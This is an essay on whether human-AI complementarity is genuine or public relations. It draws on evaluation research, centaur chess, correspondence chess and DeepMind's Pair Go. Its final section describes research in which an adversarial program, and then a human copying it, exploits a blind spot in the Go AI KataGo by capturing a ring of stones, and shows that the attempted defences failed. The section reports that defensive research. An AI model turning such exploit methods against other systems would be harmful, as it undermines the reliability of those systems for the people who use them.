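# Human-AI collaboration as a goal of AI labs: real complementarity or public relations

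## What complementarity means and how to test for it

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system work together on one task. For example, a radiologist consults a program's opinion while reading a scan, a programmer hands part of a job to a coding agent, or a mathematician tries out ideas on a language model. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable systems, often say they are building AI to work with people rather than replace them.

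The claim that people and AI complement each other could mean that people do better work with the AI than without it, or that a person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. Many systems meet only the first, weaker standard, so a lab that has shown only that its AI helps people has not shown that people improve on what the AI can do alone.

Researchers say a human-AI team shows complementarity when it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone, and augmentation when it does better than the human alone, even if the AI alone would have done better still. Automation, the usual contrast, means that the AI does the task alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call complementarity "synergy". They think most people who talk about the potential of human-AI teams implicitly mean this, because without it one would simply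 use whichever of the two is better.

Both standards reduce to a subtraction:

- complementarity = team score − the higher of the two solo scores
- augmentation = team score − human score

Suppose that doctors alone diagnose 70 of 100 cases correctly, an AI alone gets 85, and doctors using the AI get 80. The AI has augmented the doctors by 10 points, but the team has not achieved complementarity, because the AI alone would have diagnosed five more cases correctly. The table compares this invented case with two real ones that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, in which the same researchers used one experimental design for different tasks.

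| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (invented) | 70 | 85 | 80 | +10 | −5 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying bird images | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |

The AI was equally accurate on the reviews and the birds, but people's accuracy differed between the two tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it, while people who are worse at the task judge this badly, so the team does worse than the AI alone. This is a hypothesis to explain two results, though it fits their wider finding that teams on average do worse than the better of their two members working alone.

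### Where a gain can come from

A team beats its better member only if it corrects more of that member's errors than it introduces. Suppose that in the 100 invented diagnoses, the doctor and the AI are both right on 60 cases, only the AI is right on 25, only the doctor is right on 10, and both are wrong on 5. The doctor then scores 70 and the AI 85, as before. If the team always keeps an answer on which the two agree, it can gain or lose only on the 35 cases where they differ. A doctor who always sided with the right answer would bring the team to 95. A team that scores 80 might have corrected 5 of the AI's 10 correctable errors and overruled the AI on 10 of the 25 cases where only the AI was right.

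In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) build a general theory on this kind of accounting. They prove that complementarity depends on each partner's ability to identify and correct the other's errors, and they apply the result to seven clinical case studies. They found what they call a dominance trap, in which clinicians corrected the AI less when it was much stronger than they were. A better AI therefore makes complementarity less likely in two ways, because it leaves fewer errors to catch and people catch a smaller share of those that remain. But complementarity could survive even when people relied too readily on the AI, provided that the two tended to make errors on different cases.

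### Why a test needs three arms

The subtraction requires three numbers, so an experiment needs three arms: people alone, the AI alone, and the team, all doing the same tasks and scored the same way.

Without the AI-alone arm, the invented hospital sees its doctors rise from 70 to 80 and reports a success. Vaccaro and colleagues noted that studies of generative AI tended to omit this arm. They also found signs that studies showing augmentation were more likely to be published, but no such signs for complementarity, which may mean that researchers and journals treat the unaided human as the natural comparison. Without the human-alone arm, nobody would notice if using the AI lowered the bird experts' score from 81 to 78, because they would still beat the AI's 73.

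Ordinary AI benchmarks leave out the human-AI team. Developers compare a model's score with a human one on a fixed set of problems, which can show that the AI has overtaken people but not how well the two would do together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, object that evaluations commonly test systems without humans, and they propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve the tasks jointly. A centaur, a term from chess, is a human and a computer working as one team.

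Even a three-arm experiment has to be interpreted by what each arm contains. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment on managing stock in which the human-AI team scored 0.534 and the better of the other two arms scored 0.484. The gain of about 10 percent is very unlikely to be chance, and it meets the definition of complementarity above. But every arm also had the help of a standard planning algorithm, so the "human-only" arm was people with software and the "AI-only" arm was a language model with the same software. The result supports adding a person to that model and software, but the experiment did not test an unaided person or an unaided model.

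The choice of tasks can determine in advance whether a test finds complementarity. *CentaurEval* (2025), a set of programming problems for human-AI teams, required each task to contain something that the best coding agents could not do and enough repetitive or low-level work to make doing it by hand inefficient. Such tasks are useful for studying how people and AI divide a job, but a team's success on them is little evidence of how common such jobs are. The parts that agents cannot do also have to be replaced whenever the agents improve.

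### Time, cost and the kind of error

A team can pass the test and still be a poor way to work. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that the criterion is relative: an unskilled person and an inaccurate AI achieve complementarity merely by being less bad together. It also ignores the size of the gain and what the gain cost. They propose subtracting the cost:

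- net gain = reduction in error − (required rate × cost of the interaction)

The required rate is the smallest improvement an institution will accept for each unit of time or money. Suppose the better of the human and the AI working alone errs on 10 percent of cases, the team errs on 8 percent, and teamwork adds four minutes per case. If an institution requires one percentage point per minute, the net gain is 2 − 4, or −2 points, and it should not use the team. If it requires only a quarter of a point per minute, the net gain is 2 − 1, or 1 point, and the team is worth using. Because the same experiment can justify a team at one institution and not at another, a claim that a team is worth having means little without a stated rate.

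Ferrario and colleagues illustrate the point with a forensic laboratory that compares recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. The examiner and the voice-recognition tool are both accurate and usually agree, so working together adds little. Each extra round of checking delays hearings and takes up the time of a scarce expert, who must document it well enough to withstand cross-examination.

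Average accuracy treats all errors alike, but Vaccaro and colleagues observe that in radiology or bail decisions a few rare errors may do most of the harm. A person who prevents those errors may be worth keeping even if the team's average accuracy is below the AI's. Where law or ethics rules out full automation, augmentation is the sensible measure. An AI that makes no errors leaves no room for complementarity, as Ferrario and colleagues note, and a person loses nothing by deferring to it.

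### Licklider's partnership and its time limit

The ambition is much older than the labs. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) compared the partnership he hoped for between people and computers to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. Licklider had tracked his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs.

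Licklider claimed the partnership would perform intellectual operations "much more effectively than man alone can perform them," which is now called augmentation. Later readers have sometimes made his claim stronger. Stefik (2023), in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AI*, says Licklider expected partnerships to do better than people or computers alone. This stronger claim fits Licklider's argument, which rests on people and computers being good at different things, but he did not write it, and in 1960 there were hardly any AI-alone scores to compare with.

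Licklider did not think symbiosis would last forever. He wrote that it was "probably not the ultimate paradigm for complex technological systems," since machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of the functions people then considered their own. He expected "a fairly long interim" of joint work first. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980, which left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," Licklider added. In *Licklider 1960*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) reads the paper as arguing that augmentation may be a passing stage on the way to full automation, though one long enough to deserve thought.

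Licklider also described some large control systems of the 1950s in which the operators mainly did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. These systems looked like partnerships from outside, but he did not consider them symbiotic and called them systems that "started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal." That a person is involved in the work is thus weak evidence that anyone designed the system for human-machine collaboration.

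### Three readings of a lab's stated goal

When a lab says it builds AI to work with people, it may mean lasting complementarity, in which people keep adding something however good the AI becomes. It may instead mean complementarity that ends as the AI improves, as in the interim Licklider described. Or the statement may just be a way of presenting the product, with little research behind it.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to distinguish lasting from temporary complementarity. In the model, a person and an AI each have information about an unknown quantity, some of it from the same sources. If the person has information the AI lacks and combines the two sets perfectly, discounting the overlap, the person adds value no matter how capable the AI is. Once the AI's information includes all of the person's, the team can at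 best match the AI.

Real people often double-count evidence. A doctor sees a worrying blood test, hears from the AI that the patient is ill, and treats this as independent confirmation, although the AI was relying on the same test. Amin and colleagues prove that a sufficiently strong AI always does better without people who make this mistake. How strong the AI must be depends on the overlap, the share of its information that the person already has. In their numerical illustration, with an overlap of 45 percent, the person and AI together do better than either alone until the AI's information is about one and a half times as precise as the person's. At 67 percent, a weak AI makes the person perform worse, and complementarity exists only while the AI's precision is between roughly 0.7 and 1.1 times the person's. Above 75 percent, it never appears. The model's most questionable assumption is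 that people's habits stay fixed as the AI improves. Amin and colleagues expect that training, or displays that separate new information from shared, would let the team keep its advantage for longer.

At least one lab leader has said openly that complementarity may be temporary. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said on a podcast in early 2026 that software engineers and AI together now outperformed either alone, but that this phase might be "very brief." He cited chess, where human-computer teams once beat computers but later stopped doing so.

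Testing the presentation reading requires different evidence, namely what a lab measured and what it trained its systems to do. A lab that wanted complementarity would have reason to test human-AI teams, since a higher solo score does not guarantee a better partner. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) ask developers to publish team results alongside solo scores whenever they release a model. They suggest a first trial using real problems from open-source software, with four conditions: a programmer alone, the AI alone, a programmer working with the AI in real time, and a programmer taking turns with it. The trial would record quality, time, how often people were right to accept the AI's suggestion or to reject it and use another, and whether their unaided skill had grown or faded afterwards.

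A lack of team tests is only moderate evidence against a lab's sincerity. Kulveit and colleagues concede that recruiting people is far slower and more expensive than running a benchmark. Academics who want such tests have also been slow to produce them. An undated project page at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists its own centaur evaluations as "currently being prepared." The gap between calls for collaboration and actual projects also exists outside the AI labs. Stefik describes years of high-level calls for collaborative AI during which funded projects typically built systems that learned or systems that supported teams, but seldom systems that did both.

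A lab's motive doesn't determine whether its product achieves complementarity. A lab might spend years studying how people and AI work together and still build a system that does better without people. Another might talk of partnership to reassure customers, workers and regulators, yet sell a product that helps people outperform both the AI alone and themselves alone. A three-arm test can show whether the partnership works. Evidence that the lab was aiming for this has to come from what it chose to measure and build, preferably from choices it made before it knew how the teams would score.

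## Chess: human-computer teams from 1998 to 2025

Chess, the precedent Amodei cited, has the longest public record of people and computers competing as teams. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Kasparov then proposed that players use computers instead of playing against them. He wanted "a synthesis of the best of man and machine," as he wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010).

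### Advanced Chess and the freestyle tournaments

Kasparov played the first match of this kind against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. Each player had an hour per game and a computer running Fritz 5, a chess-playing program, or engine. In two of the six games, they could also look up past games in a large database. The match ended 3–3. León continued to host these events under the name Advanced Chess, and the Indian grandmaster Viswanathan Anand won three in a row from 1999 to 2001. These events could not show whether a grandmaster with an engine was better than the engine alone, because no engine played without a human partner.

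Freestyle chess let entrants form teams, run as many computers as they liked and take advice from anyone, as long as they moved within the time limit. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle tournaments, known as the PAL/CSS events, on a German chess server between 2005 and 2008.

A team called ZackS won the first of them. According to Kasparov's essay, the team was two American amateurs who used three computers at once and beat grandmasters with engines of their own. He attributed their win to their skill at "coaching" the computers to look deeply into particular positions. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, did badly in the event against strong players with ordinary laptops. Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" beat a strong computer alone and, more surprisingly, a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

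People have quoted this formula ever since, but it rests on one tournament. Nobody measured the amateurs' process separately, so the main evidence that it was better is that they won. They also had three computers, and another program could have compared the outputs. Hydra recovered quickly too, as an entry that ran on it, Zorchamp, won the second event. Some later results do fit the formula. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won two of the eight tournaments, presumably in large part because he knew his engine well.

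### Regan's comparison with engines alone

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan supplied the comparison that León lacked. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013), he took 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments, each at least 100 moves long, and compared them with 849 performances by engines playing alone in the same years. About half of the engine performances came from international computer championships and half from CEGT, a series of long matches between engines. Regan had a newer engine, Stockfish 4, examine the moves, and he rated each performance in three ways:

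- move-matching: the percentage of moves that agreed with Stockfish's first choice
- raw error: the value that an average move gave away, as Stockfish judged it
- scaled error: the same quantity, with errors counting for less when one side was already ahead, because players make larger errors in such positions

The two groups were almost the same size, so if they had played equally well, each should have taken about half of the top places. On move-matching, freestyle teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two error measures, they took slightly less than half of the top places.

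The teams thus chose Stockfish's preferred move more often, but had no similar lead on error, the value their moves gave away. This could happen if they usually chose well but made larger errors when they chose badly, though Regan did not test that explanation. Regan traced the teams' weaker showing on error to the CEGT matches, whose engines did much better than those in other computer events. Extra time may have helped the CEGT engines, which had two hours for their first 40 moves and more after that, while freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move.

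Regan's main caveat concerned an older version of the study, which used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate moves. Many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, so Rybka 3 may have favoured moves that resembled its own. Switching to Stockfish 4 removed most of that problem, since only an ancestor of Stockfish, under another name, existed in 2008. Stockfish 4 rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players did. Regan argued that a quick evaluation can still detect differences in quality over thousands of moves, even if it misses most errors.

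The study compares teams with single engines, but a freestyle team could run several, so some of the teams' lead on move-matching may have come from the extra engines rather than from the human players. The study is still the best evidence that human-computer teams in chess were once at least as good as engines alone. It supports complementarity on one of three measures, for 2005 to 2008.

Engines then kept improving while freestyle tournaments became rarer. In 2017 the server Infinity Chess held the Ultimate Challenge, in which engines and centaurs competed against each other for $20,000 in prizes. An engine named Zor won, and the best centaur, Thomas A. Anderson of Germany, came third. One tournament is a small sample, but people with engines no longer had an obvious advantage over engines alone, even in a competition designed for them.

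Many players did not accept this. In *Talking Modern Correspondence Chess*, Nastasio (2018) introduced an interview with the American player Wolff Morrow by calling the centaur the strongest chess player on the planet. He thought that AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind that had learned chess by playing against itself, would struggle to win even one game against such a player. Morrow was equally sure that AlphaZero would not beat him. Both men had in mind a slower form of chess, which gives a person much more time to contribute.

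### Correspondence chess and the disappearance of wins

In correspondence chess, players send each other moves by post or, more recently, through a website. Finalists in the world championship have 50 days for every ten moves, and a final takes two years or more. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, so its title contests are played between human-computer teams with almost unlimited time. These are the conditions in which human judgement would be most likely to improve on an engine, if it still can.

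Winning has become steadily harder. The figures below for the 24th and 29th finals come from ICCF's tables, *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*.

| Final | Years | Champion | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | Hans Berliner | 12 |
| 24th | 2009–2011 | Marjan Šemrl | 6 |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | Aleksandr Dronov | 3 |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | Jon Edwards | 2 |
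| 33rd | 2022–2025 | ten joint champions | 1 each |

The last two rows overstate how often players won. In the 32nd final, each of the 17 players played every other once, for a total of 136 games. *32nd ICCF WC Statistics*, a count posted on a chess forum, gives 119 draws and 17 decisive games. The ICCF crosstable, which Edwards (2023) reprints in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, has the same totals. Steffen Bock lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), a chess column in The Spectator, concluded from the abrupt end of his games in satisfactory positions that he had forfeited nearly all of them.

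Edwards, an American who had retired from university administration to play and teach chess, won the title with two wins and 14 draws. One win was against Bock. In *Artificial Intelligence and Correspondence Chess* (Edwards, 2023), he attributes the other, against Miroslav Michalek, to a clerical error in which Michalek apparently entered the wrong move. Three other players also scored nine points, each by beating Bock and one other opponent, and the tie-break gave more credit for beating opponents who finished higher. The win over Michalek gave Edwards the title, by 68.25 to 68, because Michalek had finished half a point above the other opponents those three had beaten.

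That leaves three decisive games in which someone may have won by playing better, although The Spectator counted only one.

The 33rd final had none. The ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins went to players whose games against Dronov, the former champion in the table above, were unfinished when he died suddenly in December 2023. Those ten players now share the title. The other six had drawn with him and finished half a point behind.

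The discussion thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023) began with the remark that 55 straight draws were no wonder "when 17 SF [Stockfish] versions playing." Another contributor guessed that the tournament might produce a single win, from someone miscopying the engine's move. Qualified players seem to have become less interested. Tani could find only 15 willing to play in the 34th final instead of the usual 17, and proposed postponing the 35th.

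### What people contributed, and why it shrank

Morrow said he listed candidate moves in a notepad by type (pawn moves, knight moves, bishop moves), played each one forward, and had the engine analyze ideas that neither he nor it had examined. He told Nastasio that he had used the same computer since 2008. He said that copying the engine's first choice would earn a player a decent rating but would not take them to the top. Edwards had two servers that together evaluated nearly 100 million positions a second, but he also denied that hardware explained his results. He weakened this claim by blaming Russia's poor finish in a team championship mainly on sanctions, which had cut its players off from powerful computers.

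The clearest human contribution was in the opening. Engines cannot search every continuation, so they spend little time on moves that soon appear to lose. A player who suspects that such a move is good can make the engine search it more deeply. Edwards did this before a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Edwards, playing White, moved a bishop on move 12 to a square that seemed to lose a knight, a move his engine had rejected for days. But four moves later White could sacrifice the bishop beside Black's king and win by force, and the engine confirmed this when Edwards started it from that position. He knew what to look for because he had written a book about this type of sacrifice. Lobanov realised the danger two moves into the line and changed course, but still lost.

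This advantage was hard to keep. The ICCF publishes finished games every month, so other players can soon use a good new move. Players can also consult online databases that evaluate every known opening move, and strong players have dropped the openings that do badly there, even ones they love. In the 32nd final, Edwards searched for weaknesses in his opponents' openings as White and found almost none. As Black, he chose lines that let his engine find a quick draw, and he drew all eight games. Morrow had predicted in 2018 that players would soon be able to prepare a set of openings and never lose.

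People also chose between engines. The economist Tyler Cowen had promoted freestyle chess as a model for future work. In 2024 he wrote, in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur Chess" Is Now Run by Computers*, that the person's main job had usually been to decide which program to follow when programs disagreed, rather than to add chess judgement. As the best engines grew stronger, there was less reason to do this. Later, engines built on different principles made the choice worth making again, but by then a program could make it. Cowen pointed to a DeepMind system that played better than AlphaZero alone by combining up to ten versions of it with different playing styles and switching between them when one got stuck.

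The third contribution was long-term planning, and Edwards's best example is his 119-move game against Sergey Osipov in the final. Edwards chose an unusual opening that kept most of the pieces on the board and led to a locked pawn structure, in which neither side could easily break through. He wanted Black's pawn on the b-file to advance three squares, one at a time. Once it had, he could move his king to safety on that side, bring both rooks to the other side and attack there.

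Such a plan takes more moves than an engine can search ahead, a limit called its horizon. If nothing changes within that limit, the engine has no basis for ranking one quiet move above another. Edwards ran his engines for five days or more on each move, and they gave more than a dozen moves the same evaluation. He therefore studied older games with similar pawn structures to decide where each piece should go, then used the engine to check for tactical mistakes. Osipov first advanced his pawn on move 71, after what Edwards counted as 37 moves of manoeuvring.

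But a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Edwards calculated that forcing the next step would take more than 50 moves. He tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw. He told Carter (2022), in *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, that he had spent thousands of hours on it, including many 12-hour days.

Edwards presents the game as proof that humans plan better than machines. It shows a person pursuing an idea that the engine did not suggest, but the game was a draw. An engine that scores a dozen moves as equal may be right if they all lead to a draw with good defence. The win over Lobanov is stronger evidence because the human idea changed the result, but it came before the engines that Edwards says transformed chess.

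Those engines use neural networks, which learn from many games to judge a position without searching every continuation to the end. In *Artificial Intelligence and Correspondence Chess*, Edwards says that their arrival changed everything, and that long manoeuvring in locked positions may be the main hope people have left. He sounded more optimistic in his magazine article of the same year, where he took the Lobanov game to mean there was "still a role for humanity." In an undated episode of the podcast Back in America, he also said that people outplay engines in locked positions. In 2018, Morrow doubted that Leela, an early neural-network engine, would catch up with the knowledge stored in correspondence databases, but within five years Edwards named it as one of the engines that had made winning so difficult.

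### Why draws cannot settle the question

The 126 draws do not show whether people still add anything, because slightly better moves may not change the result. A chess player wins only if the opponent makes an error large enough to lose. If a team plays slightly better than an engine but neither makes such an error, the game is still a draw.

Another limitation of the correspondence finals is that every entrant is a human-computer team. The results can show that no player's judgement was good enough to beat another player's, but not how someone who only copied the engine would do. Edwards considers it a fantasy that anyone could hold a correspondence master to a draw by running Stockfish on a laptop, and challenges doubters to prove him wrong. The ICCF could test this by entering a few engines without human help and giving them the same hardware and number of days per move as the other entrants.

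The test would also need starting positions in which a small advantage could affect the result. According to The Spectator, the Top Chess Engine Championship starts its games from risky, unbalanced positions because its engines would otherwise draw too often. If the team and the engine each played both sides of such a position, a slightly better team might win one game and draw the other.

Until someone runs that trial, the fairest reading is that any remaining human advantage is too small to win games between top players. Whether people still improve on an engine playing alone remains open. The difference may not matter much in practice. Edwards advises anyone who wants to compete at his level to retire, buy a powerful server or two and install a generator at home. An institution that took human time into account, as Ferrario and colleagues recommend, would be unlikely to devote thousands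 of hours to a draw.

### The skills that engines replaced

Even while centaurs were doing well, the best human chess players did not necessarily make the best partners for an engine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in conventional chess, centaur chess, and engine chess, in which people choose and tune the engines but the engines decide the moves. Ordinary playing strength predicted success in conventional chess but not in the two settings with engines. The engines did not explain who won either, since everybody could get a good one.

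A separate ability to work with engines did predict success, and it was unrelated to ordinary chess skill or even negatively correlated with it. This supports Kasparov's point about process much better than ZackS's victory does, because it does not depend on one surprising result. It also fits what Edwards says about his own habits. He loves the Kan Sicilian opening but won't use it in correspondence games because he considers it a risk there. A strong player has more favourite ideas to give up and more confidence in rejecting the engine's advice. However, Krakowski and colleagues measured an association, which may have other causes.

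The researchers call the new ability evidence of "complementation" between people and machines, but this is not complementarity, because they were explaining why some people with engines did better than others. Those differences could exist even if everyone made the engine's play worse, and the most successful people would then be those who worsened it least. Engine chess still involves people too, since someone selects and adjusts the program. A business that expected to keep people in this role would need to know whether their work improved on the standard settings.

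### The dispute over what chess teaches

Kasparov and Cowen both drew a hopeful lesson from freestyle chess. If amateurs with good methods could beat both grandmasters and supercomputers, workers in other fields might also prosper by learning to work with machines. Cowen developed this idea in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*. He did not promise that human-computer teams would keep their edge in chess, and by the end of that year he was saying that it was getting difficult to see much advantage in them over engines alone.

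Kasparov held on to the idea for longer. His 2017 book, reviewed by Collins in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, accepts that machines will be better than humans at chess for the rest of history but repeats the claim about process. The two positions are compatible, since an engine can beat every human and still play better with human help. But the book's evidence for such help was the same ZackS victory, from 12 years earlier.

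In a 2018 Reddit discussion, after someone credited Cowen with the idea that people and machines would work together in future, the writer Gwern Branwen called it "very irresponsible" to encourage complacency, since there had never been a reason to expect engines to stop improving. Gwern estimated that the centaur era in chess lasted "barely a decade" and would have ended sooner if researchers had not lost interest in computer chess after Deep Blue. avturchin (2018), in *Gwern About Centaurs*, reposted the comment and claimed in the title that no useful human-machine combination would work for more than ten years. Gwern wrote more cautiously that chess and Go are "not very comforting precedents."

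The estimate of a decade depends on which events mark the start and end. The engine's victory in the Ultimate Challenge came 19 years after León and 12 years after the first PAL/CSS event. Regan's error measures suggest that some engines had caught up before 2008, but in 2017 Edwards was still finding winning moves that engines had missed. Gwern said that the tournaments had stopped too early to show when people became a burden. A decade is a reasonable guess for fast games, but correspondence players kept an advantage for longer.

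A reader called norswap replied to the repost that games with limited options and complete information do not easily generalise to everything people do. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from chess while the results suited them. That criticism is fair, but it does not answer norswap's objection. If norswap is right, the early success of human-machine teams in chess and their later decline are both weak evidence of how such teams will do in offices and hospitals.

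Edwards readily generalises from correspondence chess, which he calls "the canary in the coal mine", and expects accountants, doctors, lawyers and taxi drivers to be under pressure within a decade. But a doctor can notice something about a patient that nobody entered into the computer, and in the model of Amin and colleagues, that kind of advantage lasts. A chess player never has it, because the engine has the whole position too.

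## Go: DeepMind's paired games and what players learned

Go players, like Go programs, can also see the whole position. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board. There are far too many possible positions to search exhaustively, and the best professionals stayed ahead of computers for almost two decades after Deep Blue. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

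A year later, DeepMind was presenting AlphaGo as a partner. In *Exploring the mysteries of Go with AlphaGo and China's top players* (2017), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and professional player Fan Hui announced a five-day Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China. They wrote that AI had made people stronger and more creative players instead of diminishing the game, as some had feared. The main event was a three-game match between AlphaGo and Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player. Another event, Pair Go, would team a professional with AlphaGo on each side, which Hassabis and Fan described as taking the idea of "learning together" quite literally.

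Ke lost all three games of the main match, which few people had expected to be close. The former world number one Gu Li had given him a 10 percent chance of winning even one, according to The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017).

### What happened in Pair Go

On 26 May 2017, Gu and an AlphaGo teammate played Black against Lian Xiao, another leading Chinese professional, and his own AlphaGo teammate. The partners in each pair took turns placing stones. According to CGTN's *What happens when AlphaGo becomes a human Go player's teammate?* (2017), the rules did not allow the professionals to discuss plans, and they had no way to coordinate with their teammates if they disagreed about strategy.

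After about 30 stones, AlphaGo began making moves that broke with Go tradition, and both professionals hesitated for long periods. Lian used up his hour of thinking time and then had to make each move within a minute. He found a weakness on the left side of the board and threatened to capture a large group of black stones, and Gu's side eventually resigned. The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017), adapted from DeepMind's own report, describes the game as smoother, with the partners agreeing with each other's moves and only occasionally surprising each other.

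Google (2017), DeepMind's owner, published complimentary comments from both players that day. Gu expected to learn a lot from AlphaGo's surprising moves. Lian thought the program could broaden the game, and compared it to a human player from several hundred years in the future, though not an invincible one. David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said the day "wasn't really about winning or losing." He also called it a glimpse of a future in which people would work with AI tools "to create something more than was ever possible before."

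### Why the game could not test complementarity

Pair Go could not support Silver's prediction because each side had one professional and AlphaGo, so one human-AI pair would beat another whatever happened. To find out whether adding a professional improved on AlphaGo, DeepMind needed to play a pair against AlphaGo alone. The players and the program were all in Wuzhen, but the schedule did not include such a game.

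In the other events, people played against AlphaGo without AI help. Ke played by himself. In Team Go, five Chinese world champions consulted each other and tried out moves on a spare board, but lost after 254 moves. AlphaGo was on both sides of the game Lian won, although the International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* joked that the win had finally given people a taste of beating AlphaGo.

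Even a game between a pair and AlphaGo alone would have been a poor test under these rules. A freestyle chess player can accept the engine's move whenever they have nothing better, but Gu and Lian each had to choose half of their side's moves without consulting AlphaGo, and could not override the moves it chose. A pair could therefore have lost even if its human partner would have helped under better rules. A fair trial would let the professional see AlphaGo's preferred move before deciding, and would run for many games, with the sides swapping colours.

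Silver did not present the exhibition game as an experiment, and it did not have to be one. But the day after, Hassabis and Silver (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo's next move* that Pair Go had shown "great potential for people to use AI systems to generate new insights". Gu's comments support this to some extent, and because the claim is about learning, it can be true even if the pair was no better than AlphaGo. They also called AlphaGo "a tool to inspire Go players" and announced that it would play no more match events. They promised a teaching tool that would show the program's analysis of positions, and released 50 games AlphaGo had played against itself for players to study.

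### Did useful teaming in Go last a year?

In the comment that avturchin reposted, Gwern estimated that the centaur era had lasted "a year at best" in Go. The estimate starts from Lee's one win in 2016, which suggested that a top player could spot positions AlphaGo had misjudged. Gwern thought that people had become a liability to the program by the Wuzhen summit 14 months later, and that its next version, AlphaGo Zero, removed any remaining doubt.

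AlphaGo improved quickly. According to the online encyclopedia Surf Wiki, DeepMind said that Master, the version that played in Wuzhen, was three stones stronger than the version Lee had faced. This means the older version would need about three extra stones at the start for an even game. DeepMind measured the gap by playing the versions against each other, so it might be different against human opponents. AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, then beat the version Lee had faced by 100 games to none.

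All of this shows that people were falling behind, but a weaker partner can still help by catching errors the stronger one misses. The summit did not test whether Master made errors that Ke or Gu could have caught. The start of Gwern's year is just as uncertain, because Lee's one win in five games against AlphaGo does not show that a person working with AlphaGo could beat AlphaGo alone. Regan compared freestyle chess teams with engines, but I know of nothing similar for Go.

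Lee's win also suggests why such a period might be short. According to Fortune's *Korean Player Beats AlphaGo* (2016), Hassabis said the loss would help his team identify weaknesses they needed to address. When a person finds an error in a program, the developers can try to train it away, and if they succeed, the program no longer needs that person's help with it.

### A blind spot that amateurs can see

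Some errors are much harder to train away. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo so that it would learn to exploit that opponent rather than play well in general.

The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. The adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home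 computer. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who avoid the mistakes it relies on.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it nine free stones, a head start that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

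KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against the new version. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, training a new adversary against each. The table gives the results when the defending program searched 65,536 positions per move.

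| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| More training from hand-made ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender | 42% |
| A different type of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

The defences made attacks more difficult. They worked well against the attacks that the programs had trained on, and one new adversary won 81 percent of games against the second defence when the defending program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. But Tseng and colleagues could always find another attack that worked, usually with a new variety of ring, and a human expert could carry out several of them. Since changing the network did not help, they suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program whose only opponent has the same blind spot may never learn of it.

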